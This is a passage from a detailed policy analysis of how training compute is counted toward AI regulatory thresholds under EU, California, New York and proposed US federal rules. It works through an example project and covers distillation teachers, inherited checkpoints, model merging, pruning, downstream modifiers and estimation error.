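The act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that bought answers from a large model and spent $8 million on its student would therefore have made a frontier model without owing any duties. A company with a hidden teacher of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have passed the $100 million test because of the teacher, and would have needed a written safety protocol before deploying the student. The clause thus targeted hidden teachers quite precisely,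 and placed no duties on most of the small developers whom critics of counting teachers worry about.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition, leaving only the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope, except that New York's requires a connection to the state and exempts academic research at colleges and universities.

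## Compute already spent on a base checkpoint

A base checkpoint gives a new model its starting weights, and with them most of what the checkpoint has learned, while a teacher gives it text or probabilities to learn from. The European Commission counts the compute that trained inherited weights but lets a provider leave out the compute that trained a teacher. Counting is harder when a different company trained the checkpoint, which can easily happen because many developers publish their models' weights.

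### Ways of building on existing weights

A developer can reuse a trained model's weights in several ways:

| Method | What the developer does | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Trains the checkpoint on more broad, general text | 6 operations per parameter per token; can match the first run |
| Fine-tuning | Trains it on a smaller set of chosen examples | The same per token, usually for far fewer tokens |
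| Merging or averaging | Combines the weights of several models with the same structure, for example by taking the mean of each weight | Almost none |
| Enlarging | Copies a small model's weights into part of a larger model and goes on training | Less than training the larger model from scratch |
| Pruning | Deletes the parameters that matter least, then usually trains the rest a little more | Almost none for the deletion |

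Continued pre-training and fine-tuning use the same operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, they differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect on the model. A rule that treats them differently therefore needs a dividing line, and the simplest is an amount of compute.

Merging and pruning need hardly any new compute. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes about 140 billion operations, which an A100 chip could perform in under a millisecond. If a rule counted only new work, the merged model would have almost no training compute.

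### The example project's checkpoint

The company in the example trained its checkpoint, also with 70 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (10 × 10^12 tokens) = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Adding the final run's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.05 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. A single run of 25 trillion tokens would have taken the same amount of compute. Even if nothing else counted, the company would have had to stop the first run at about 8.8 trillion tokens to stay under the threshold.

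The total is 5 percent over the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so a second honest estimate could come out below the threshold. A lower estimate would not help this company, because the compute used to generate its private synthetic data also counts.

The case for counting a checkpoint's compute is stronger than for counting a teacher's. Training the checkpoint produced the weights that the final run adjusted, and its compute is mostly pre-training compute, which is what the scaling laws describe. Leaving it out would also let any developer halve its count by pausing halfway through a run.

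One could reasonably argue for counting the compute already used on a base checkpoint at a discount. Training methods and data improve, so 4 × 10^24 FLOP used on an old checkpoint may contribute less than the same amount used today. Further training can also overwrite part of what the checkpoint learned. But a discount would require a measure of how much the old training still contributes, and only the developer could supply that.

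### How the EU counts inherited weights

The European Commission counts the compute spent on a base checkpoint under two rules. Under its rule on reused weights, if a provider creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or by integrating existing weights (for example, as the starting point for training), the cumulative total includes the compute that trained those weights. Under its lifecycle rule, everything a provider develops from its own large pre-training run remains the same model.

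The overlap is useful because it isn't clear when a new lifecycle begins. The Commission describes a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. The example project's final run arguably fits that description, and so does the run that produced its checkpoint. The checkpoint's compute counts under the lifecycle rule if the final run continues the old model, and under the rule on reused weights if it begins a new one, so the total is the same either way.

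According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the consultation draft would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model once the modification used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 threshold then proposed. The final version drops this rule, and Orrick reads it as meaning that a provider's later development never creates a new model. On that reading, a company that trains an old model further every few months has one model with a growing compute total.

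The change also affects deadlines, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 to a model's entire lifecycle. A provider can therefore keep training an old model without losing the later deadline, at least until the total training compute is high enough that the Commission doubts it is still the same model.

Merging models can lead to double counting. Suppose a company pre-trains a base with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions with 10^24 FLOP each, and averages them. If it adds the versions' full totals, it gets 1.6 × 10^25. If it counts the shared base once, it gets 9 × 10^24 and stays under the threshold. The base's operations happened only once, so the lower figure is surely right, but the Commission's wording doesn't rule out the higher one. When the merged models share no ancestor, their totals add up. Merging two models of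 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, even if the average is no better than either of them.

### When another company trained the checkpoint

The AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified. It defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, and under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model can turn it into a new one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) takes these provisions together as support for treating the modifier as a provider, but leaves open how large the modification must be. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as an attempt to fill this gap.

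The Commission calls an actor that modifies another provider's model a downstream modifier. The modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original model's compute because the compute for a given amount of new data grows with the size of the model. For an unchanged dense model, the parameter count cancels out, so a modifier exceeds a third of the original's compute when it trains on more than a third as many tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 trillion, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion.

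The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The FAQ presents the one-third figure as the condition itself, but the guidelines call it indicative, so a company just below a third has less certainty than the FAQ suggests.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, a fallback limit applies. This is a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. The lower limit can be very strict. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third would be about 2.7 × 10^24, eighty times the lower limit. A company fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would reach that limit after about 80 billion tokens,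 so it has a strong reason to estimate the original's compute. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can count the parameters, which leaves only the number of training tokens to work out.

#### The example company with an open-weight base

Suppose the company in the example downloaded an open-weight checkpoint that another company had trained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The final run uses four and a half times the one-third threshold of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model.

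When a company becomes a provider by modifying an existing model, Recital 109 of the EU AI Act limits its duties to the modification. The company has to document its own training, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

Recital 109 limits what a modifier has to document, but the modifier probably still has to count the compute used to train the base model. The Commission's rule on reused weights has no exception for weights that someone else trained, so the modified model's cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the company has to notify. The company could object that the Commission's section on modifiers describes only one route to the systemic-risk duties, modifying a model that already has systemic risk. But a footnote elsewhere in the guidelines lists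 crossing 10^25 FLOP as a separate ground for notification and doesn't restrict it to original providers.

Other combinations give less sensible results:

| Original model (FLOP) | Modifier adds (FLOP) | Share of original | Combined (FLOP) | Who has systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 150% | 1.05 × 10^25 | The modifier |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 31% | 1.05 × 10^25 | Nobody |
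| 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 35% | 1.08 × 10^25 | The modifier |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 25% | 1.5 × 10^25 | The original provider, for the original model |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 38% | 1.65 × 10^25 | Both, each for its own model |

In the second row, the finished model is over the threshold, but no one legally counts as its provider. The original provider's model took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the modifier used too little compute to become a provider. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a third more compute then takes the total past 10^25. In a particular case, the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider by finding that the change was significant despite the low share of compute.

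Estimates are also too rough to distinguish the second row from the third. If a modifier's estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is accurate to within 30 percent, a third of the true figure could be anywhere from 1.9 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the original model has no systemic risk, the narrower of the Commission's two definitions of training compute applies, and only compute that directly updates parameters counts. For example, a modifier might use 10^24 FLOP to further train a model that was originally trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the data for that further training. The modifier has then used 12.5 percent of the original's compute under the narrow definition and 50 percent under the cumulative one.

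Several companies can also modify a model one after another. If one adds 30 percent to an open-weight model's compute and another adds 30 percent to the result, neither passes the one-third threshold, but together they have added 69 percent to the original's compute. The Commission doesn't say whether to add up successive modifications, even by the same company. Pistillo and Villalobos, who propose their own fine-tuning limit, would add them up.

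#### Old models and hosted fine-tuning

Someone who modifies a model can owe duties sooner than the company that made it. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance reads the guidelines as applying the rules to anyone who significantly changes a pre-August 2025 model after that date, while the original provider would have until 2027 for the same weights. The firm expects this to raise practical questions, including how a modifier could summarise data for a model whose original provider has published nothing yet.

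Many companies fine-tune through a provider's API and never hold the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer modified the model. If the provider did, the lifecycle rule would make each customer's version part of the provider's model. Adding the compute from a thousand customers' fine-tuning to one total would make no sense, because no single set of weights was trained with all of it.

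Lawmakers could instead require original developers to prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, an option listed in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). A company that sells fine-tuning through an API could easily enforce such a limit because the work runs on its own machines, but a company that has published its model's weights could not.

### Whose compute California counts

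When a company builds on its own checkpoint, SB 53 counts the compute used in both the original run and the later training. That puts the example project at about a tenth of the threshold.

The text is less clear about a company that starts from another developer's weights. The definitions, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, count modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording doesn't specify who trained the preceding model or assign the original training run to a particular developer. If one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the most natural reading is that the modified model took 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model.

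The second company would still not be a frontier developer. That term covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second company used only 2 × 10^25 operations. The first company used 9 × 10^25 but never trained a frontier model. Neither would have duties under the law, although a single company doing all the same work would. One could argue that the second company "used" the earlier compute by building on it, but that is a strained reading of the phrase.

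A company must pass 10^26 by itself to be a frontier developer, so someone else's compute can never make it one. That compute can still matter if the company is already a frontier developer because of another model. Frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model, and a model built on someone else's weights might qualify only if the original training run counts.

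The definitions also leave room for a corporate group to divide training among its companies. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a frontier developer is large, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. One subsidiary could train the base and another could continue it, each staying below 10^26. A court might well disregard an arrangement made for that purpose, but the legislature could have prevented the argument by mentioning affiliates in both definitions.

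### Two runs under the federal proposal

The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register would have counted each training run separately. Suppose a company finished a run of 7 × 10^25 operations in March, and in June started another of the same size from the saved weights. The resulting model would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but the company would have had nothing to report, even if it had planned both runs from the start.

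The department could have replied that both were parts of one run, especially if the company had planned them as one project. That argument weakens as the gap between the runs grows, and it hardly works if a different company did the second run. A merge would not have counted at all, because averaging two sets of weights involves no learning from data.

A company that had reported a run would have had to confirm by email, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had no further reportable activity. It could have done so truthfully even after two runs of 7 × 10^25 operations each.

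### California's earlier fine-tuning trigger

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had explicit rules for models modified by another company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, describes them. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and counted as its developer. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations was a "covered model derivative" of the original.

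The original developer had to guard against unsafe modification of its model and provide reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. At the 3 × 10^25 trigger, responsibility for a modified copy passed from the original developer to the one that modified it.

The final version added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the chip price and speeds used in the earlier estimates, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $34 million to $56 million, so the condition would have mattered only once computing became several times cheaper.

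SB 1047's trigger of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30 percent of the original compute for a model just over the main threshold, close to the EU's one-third. Because the trigger was a fixed amount, it would have been only 3 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^27 operations. The bill would have let a state body update the figures from 2027, and that body could have corrected this.

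SB 1047's fine-tuning trigger applied only if the starting model was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a smaller model would not have counted toward the threshold. A company could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and argued that neither part of the definition applied. SB 53 closes that gap when one developer does all the work, because it adds the compute for later modifications to that of the original run. But it has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule for passing responsibility to a second developer.

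### Cases the texts do not settle

#### A base that learned from synthetic data

Suppose the company's 400-billion-parameter generator had produced half a trillion of the example checkpoint's training tokens, again at a yield of 10 percent. Generating them would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model inherits the checkpoint's training compute, which the Commission defines in two ways. The company adds 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the narrow definition and 8.2 × 10^24 under the cumulative one.

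The larger figure seems right because the general rule for the 10^25 threshold covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the generated text contributed through the checkpoint. A company that downloaded the checkpoint would have trouble following this rule, because it can't tell from the weights which training tokens were synthetic or how many generated tokens the developer discarded.

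#### A model with a few reused layers

A developer may reuse only part of an old model. Suppose a new model has 80 layers of equal size, and the developer copies 8 of them from a checkpoint that took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and initializes the other 72 randomly. The project's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP if the whole checkpoint counts, and about 6.7 × 10^24 if only a tenth of it counts, in proportion to the weights reused. The developer has to notify only in the first case.

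A proportional count matches the arithmetic, since each layer's share of the operations is roughly its share of the parameters. But the copied layers were trained together with the other 72, whose outputs and error signals affected every update. Counting the whole checkpoint accounts for this but gives unreasonable results in extreme cases. A small model that borrowed one layer from the example's teacher would have 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP added to its count. The Commission asks for the compute used "to train the combined model weights", which fits the proportional count slightly better because only the copied weights end up in the combined model.

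#### A pruned copy of a larger model

Suppose the company deleted all but 70 billion of its teacher's 400 billion parameters, then trained the rest on a trillion tokens. The new training would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the surviving weights come from a run of 3.6 × 10^25, so the pruned model is far over the EU threshold. If the company instead trained a new 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on the teacher's answers, it could leave out the 3.6 × 10^25. The two small models might perform alike, but the pruned model's total includes the teacher's training compute because it reuses the teacher's weights.

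Developers can combine the methods by pruning a model and then using the original as a teacher to recover lost performance. The exclusion for teachers shouldn't cover the original model's training compute in this case, because the pruned copy still contains weights learned in that training run.

The one-third rule works badly when another company does the pruning. A third of the teacher's compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier would reach that after training the full-size model on 5 trillion tokens, but a pruned copy with 70 billion parameters would need about 29 trillion, because each token takes much less compute. The Commission's reason for a relative limit depends on the model staying the same size. A modifier could retrain a pruned copy very thoroughly without becoming a provider under the criterion, even though this would probably change the copy more than continued training would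 change the full model.

#### Several products from one base

Companies often develop one base into several products, such as a general assistant, a coding model and a small model for phones. Suppose the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three products took another 2 × 10^24. Each product's weights then reflect 8 × 10^24 FLOP. But under the lifecycle rule all three count as one model, and adding the compute for all three products to the base gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

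The purpose of the threshold favours counting compute separately for each product, because the coding model learned nothing from the phone model's training. The Commission's general rule also supports this, since it concerns compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. However, the Commission also says that later development does not create new models, so it is unclear what a separate count would apply to. A provider could track the product with the most training compute and notify the Commission if that product's total crosses 10^25 FLOP.

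California has no lifecycle rule, and a base checkpoint's compute counts in full toward each product built on it. If the base used 8 × 10^25 operations and two products each add 3 × 10^25, each product totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model.

### How much extra training changes a model

The Commission does not cite measurements for its one-third figure. Pistillo and Villalobos show how they derived their lower figure of 15 percent, but they proposed it for a different purpose. The US executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward a model's total, so Pistillo and Villalobos recommended adding it only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute.

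They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result from Google DeepMind, in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. By their reading, the loss in those experiments varies by about 1 percent by chance, so a fall of 2 percent is the smallest that a researcher could be confident about. The extra compute needed for that is

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 percent,

which they rounded up to 15 to avoid false positives. The same formula puts the effect of the Commission's extra third at a fall in loss of about 4 percent. For the example project, where the final run raises the total to 2.5 times the checkpoint's compute, the fall is about 13 percent.

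These figures describe general pre-training, and fine-tuning may behave quite differently. The law also assumes that a developer increases the model's size and its data together, while fine-tuning usually leaves the size unchanged. A 2 percent fall in loss marks the point where a researcher could statistically detect a difference, which may be far from the point where a model acquires a dangerous ability.

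Other evidence in the same paper suggests that 15 percent is too high to catch some important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos compare the test scores of three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with those of their base models. Fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the original compute in every case, yet it could affect scores significantly, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite UL2R, a method that greatly improved performance on later tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

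They nevertheless prefer a high limit because a low one would be impractical. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pre-training compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Fifteen percent of a $100 million training run is $15 million, which keeps individuals and small research groups out of scope.

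#### Enlarging a trained model

When a developer enlarges a model, the EU count includes the small model's compute under the rule on reused weights. The remaining concern is that the enlarged model may reach a given performance with fewer operations than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent, based on experiments such as these:

| Method | Model enlarged or tested | Reported saving in operations |
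|---|---|---|
| LiGO | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
| LiGO | BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| RAPTR | BERT-Base | 33% |
| Mango | BERT-Base | 39.2% |
| Mango | GPT-Base | 59.9% |
| Mango | DeiT-B | 76.4% |

They suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for enlarged models in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. If the savings held at the example project's scale, a model equivalent to its checkpoint and final run would take between 2.5 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the present threshold.

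That is a big assumption. BERT-Base (2018) and GPT2-Medium (2019) are language models with about 110 million and 350 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the example's model. The 76 percent figure comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier, and the best result for a language model in the table is 60 percent. The range also doesn't show whether developers of the largest models enlarge them in this way.

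#### Post-training on a shared base

Evidence from reasoning models, most of it outside estimates, is more directly relevant to the fine-tuning limits. Epoch AI and its co-writers estimate that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That would count under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal but is below the Commission's one-third threshold, so another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's published base would not have become a provider under the Commission's criterion.

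By the same estimates, OpenAI's o1-high took less than 10 percent extra compute on top of GPT-4o, which would put it below both limits. Training doesn't explain all of o1's gains, but it is hard to call o1 an insignificant change to GPT-4o. A company that made such a change to someone else's model would have no obligations under the one-third criterion.

Both estimates concern models from 2024 and early 2025, and reinforcement learning has probably taken a larger share of compute since then. Epoch AI and its co-writers reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that used one fifth as much compute as pre-training would reach one third in about a month and equal pre-training in two to four months. Modifiers that could afford that much reinforcement learning would then become providers under the Commission's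 criterion, while those copying o1's 2024 recipe would still fall outside it.

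## One project counted under each rule and each proposed standard

The example project has four amounts of compute that a rule might count, and the table adds them one at a time. Because the US thresholds are ten times the EU's, the last column shows an invented project in which every amount is ten times as big.

| Compute added | Amount (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Running total at ten times the scale |
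|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Training the base checkpoint | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Generating synthetic data | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.85 × 10^25 | 1.85 × 10^26 |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5.45 × 10^25 | 5.45 × 10^26 |

The final run is 12 percent of the full total, so the choice of rule can change the project's count almost ninefold.

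### Totals under the laws and the federal proposal

| Text | What counts | Example project (FLOP) | At ten times the scale | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Final run, checkpoint, synthetic data | 1.85 × 10^25 | 1.85 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, if the company publishes the synthetic data | Final run, checkpoint | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| California SB 53, read literally | Final run, checkpoint | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
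| Commerce Department proposal, student | Final run | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Commerce Department proposal, teacher | Teacher's own run | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

The EU result is the firmest of these. If the true figure were 30 percent below the reported 1.85 × 10^25, it would still be 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. A company that kept every generated token would also exceed the threshold, at 1.13 × 10^25, with the checkpoint counted.

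Publishing the synthetic data, if the European Commission's exemption covers it, would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP off the total and leave the company 5 percent over the threshold. The company could then get under the threshold by cutting about 1.2 trillion of the final run's 15 trillion tokens, which would make little difference to the model.

The 30 percent margin can decide whether a company with a total this close to the threshold has to notify the Commission. The margin is a share of the reported figure, so if the true total is 1.05 × 10^25, any estimate between about 8.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 is accurate enough. A company that estimated 9 × 10^24 would not have to notify, while one with an identical project that estimated 1.05 × 10^25 would. A low estimate is easiest to defend before training, when the company is forecasting. Afterwards it knows the parameter count and the number of tokens,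 and would struggle to present an estimate 20 percent too low as its best judgement.

SB 53 has no stated margin and no approved method, so the company has some freedom in how it estimates the larger project's 1.05 × 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one calculated from a model's architecture and one from its hardware, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware estimate were lower by that factor, it would be 7.5 × 10^25, well under the threshold. The company is a frontier developer either way, because its teacher took 3.6 × 10^26 operations, but the choice of method determines whether it has to publish the required information about the student when it releases the model. New York's amended act has the same compute threshold and would raise the same question.

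Under the Commerce proposal, the larger company would have had to report the teacher's run but neither of the student's two runs. If it had kept the teacher in-house and sold only the student, the government would have received no report on the model that customers used. If it had bought the teacher's answers from another firm, it would have had nothing to report.

### Published standards for the count

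The Frontier Model Forum's brief on measuring compute was apparently the only public guidance on how to count it for some time, and the Forum's members are among the companies that the thresholds affect. The Forum's publications list dates the brief to 2 May 2024 and showed no later version as of September 2026. The brief doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data, though the Forum published a separate brief called *Adversarial Distillation* in February 2026.

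Two of its principles nevertheless suggest an answer for the example. The first is that developers should leave out discarded branches of a model, because no information from them is explicitly part of the finished one. By the same reasoning, the checkpoint's compute should count, since the final run trains its weights. The second is that models are separate unless the developer trained them together at least in part, and the example company trained its teacher separately. The most natural total is therefore 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone could argue for counting the teacher because its generated text carries information into the student, but calling that information an explicit part of the model is a stretch.

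When several variants of one base each exceed a threshold, the Forum would also have the developer report only the best one in each period of, for example, six months. This would avoid a lot of nearly identical paperwork. But the developer may choose the best variant by its own overall judgement, so a variant that is weaker overall but best at, say, finding software vulnerabilities could go unreported.

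Under Casper, Bailey and Schreier's seven principles in *Practical Principles* (2025), the example project totals 5.45 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU figure. They criticized DeepSeek's budget for leaving out the cost of the model V3 learned from, so a consistent count has to include the teacher's training.

Their exemption for open resources can lower this total sharply. If the company published its synthetic data the day before training, the total wouldn't change, because the exemption doesn't cover a developer's own releases from about the last six months. If it published the data and waited longer than that to train, the 8 × 10^24 FLOP of generation would no longer count. The teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 presumably wouldn't count either, since the teacher contributed only through the published text, and the total would fall to 1.05 × 10^25. If the company had also started from another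 firm's open-weight checkpoint, only the final run would count.

So the strictest of these standards can also produce the smallest number, even for a model that is no less capable. It excludes the compute behind open datasets and models because everyone can use them, so counting that compute does little to show which developers are ahead. But there is no obvious reason to exclude it from a threshold meant to identify dangerous models. The EU rule takes a middle position, exempting public data but counting inherited weights even when they are public.

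The more useful part of *Practical Principles* may be its call for itemised reports. If the example company reported its four amounts separately, the Commission could add up three of them and California could add up two. A regulator that changed its rule could also recalculate old totals without asking for new figures.

Erben and colleagues made a third proposal in their study for the Commission's research centre. Under it, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. The search counts because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them. Counting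 only the training would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

Text that a separate generator writes in advance fails both tests. The company could store it and train some other model on it, so Erben and colleagues would leave out the generation compute, just as they would the effort of writing a book. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation. The Commission drew on the same pool of experts for its guidelines but counted the compute used for private generation.

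They would count a teacher's forward passes when it supplies probabilities instead of text, and they list this kind of distillation among the processes that depend on the model's current state. That classification seems right only when the teacher scores text that the student has just written. A teacher's probabilities for an existing web page are the same whatever the student has learned so far, and the developer can save them to train another student.

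| Standard | What the example company adds up | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Final run, checkpoint | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI database | Final run, checkpoint | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Final run, checkpoint | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| The same, if the teacher also supplied probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens | Final run, checkpoint, scoring passes | 2.25 × 10^25 |
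| *Practical Principles* | All four amounts | 5.45 × 10^25 |
| *Practical Principles*, if the data has been public for over six months | Final run, checkpoint | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The figure in the third row could be lower. For models built from existing weights, including by parameter initialisation, Erben and colleagues suggest taking the largest constituent's compute instead of the sum. For the example, that might be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the larger of its two runs. They probably had other cases in mind, such as a developer combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count that as 10^25 FLOP unless developers started to exploit the rule, whereas the Forum would count the compute of all ten if the developer then trained the combination further.

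They also propose that developers estimate compute by both methods and average the results. Their main text asks for the geometric mean, but their annex asks for the harmonic mean. If the example's hardware estimate were 7.5 × 10^24, either average would be about 8.8 × 10^24, which would put the project under the EU threshold. Developers would not have to track in detail techniques that together take less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. A developer with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of tracked compute could then really have used about 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds work in factors of ten, so errors of this size hardly matter. That is fair for sorting models roughly, but the duties start at an exact number. They would also raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which would put the example project under it on every count in the table.

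### What a developer can measure

Of the three tests from the opening section, the weight-update test needs the fewest figures, but even those depend on conventions. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a paper that trains small language models, writes the whole cost of a training run in one line:

compute = 6 × student size × tokens trained on + 2 × teacher size × tokens scored + 2 × student size × tokens generated.

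A token counts twice if the model trains on it twice. Prompt tokens count even when the model learns only from the answer, since the chips still process them. In reinforcement learning, where the model makes several attempts at one task, the prompt counts once per attempt. With a 500-token prompt and 16 attempts of 1,500 tokens each, the training pass covers 32,000 tokens. A developer who counted the prompt only once would get 24,500. The correct figure is about 30 percent higher, a difference as large as the EU's whole margin.

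The formula has no term for training the teacher, and this is where the contribution test becomes difficult to apply. A company that trained its own teacher can calculate that compute as easily as the student's. A company that bought a teacher's answers can't, and some datasets draw on many models at once. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

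Even the compute used for generation can be hard to estimate for a real model. Epoch AI and its co-writers estimate that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget. The estimate can only be rough because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, which generated the data. The same writers call phi-4 a relatively extreme case, well known for its large share of synthetic data. By comparison, generation in the example project took 127 percent as much compute as its final run.

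The payment test uses bills, which every company keeps. Suppose the example company pays $2 per hour for chips like the H100, which run at 40 percent of their peak speed in training and 10 percent in generation:

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 4.4 million | $9 million |
| Base checkpoint | 2.9 million | $6 million |
| Synthetic data | 22.5 million | $45 million |
| Teacher | 25.3 million | $51 million |

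The project costs about $110 million, and the final run accounts for 8 percent of that. Generation costs five times as much as the final run but takes only 1.3 times as many operations. Cost is therefore a poor proxy for operations when much of the work is generation. A company would also have to decide which of its experiments belong to which model.

### Counting the same operations twice

Critics of inclusive counts often object that they count some compute more than once. This can mean two things. If one operation appears twice in a single model's total, the total is wrong. For merged models, Erben and colleagues avoid this error by having the developer count a shared base once and add only the compute unique to each version. The Commission could adopt the same wording, which would settle a case its guidelines leave open.

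Counting one operation in the totals of several models is less clearly a mistake. Epoch AI and its co-writers note that Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, though it trained one of the two alongside Behemoth. A rule that counted the teacher's training would put at least part of Behemoth's compute into both totals. This does no harm when a threshold applies to one model at a time, but it would inflate an estimate of the industry's compute or electricity use made by adding up the totals of all models.

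Studies of resource use have a good reason to divide the resources used to generate data among the models trained on it. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measures the energy used in distillation, in which a teacher generates each dataset once for students of several sizes. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic text, and notes that generation accounts for a smaller share of resource use each time someone trains another model on the released data.

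Dividing shared compute among models works badly for a threshold, because a model's total would then depend on what the company did afterwards. Suppose the example company had trained its student from random weights, so that only the final run belonged to that student alone. The teacher's training and the synthetic data come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Splitting that among eleven students and adding each one's final run would put each at about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. A twelfth student would bring all of them just under the EU threshold, including the ones already on sale.

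### How far back the chain goes

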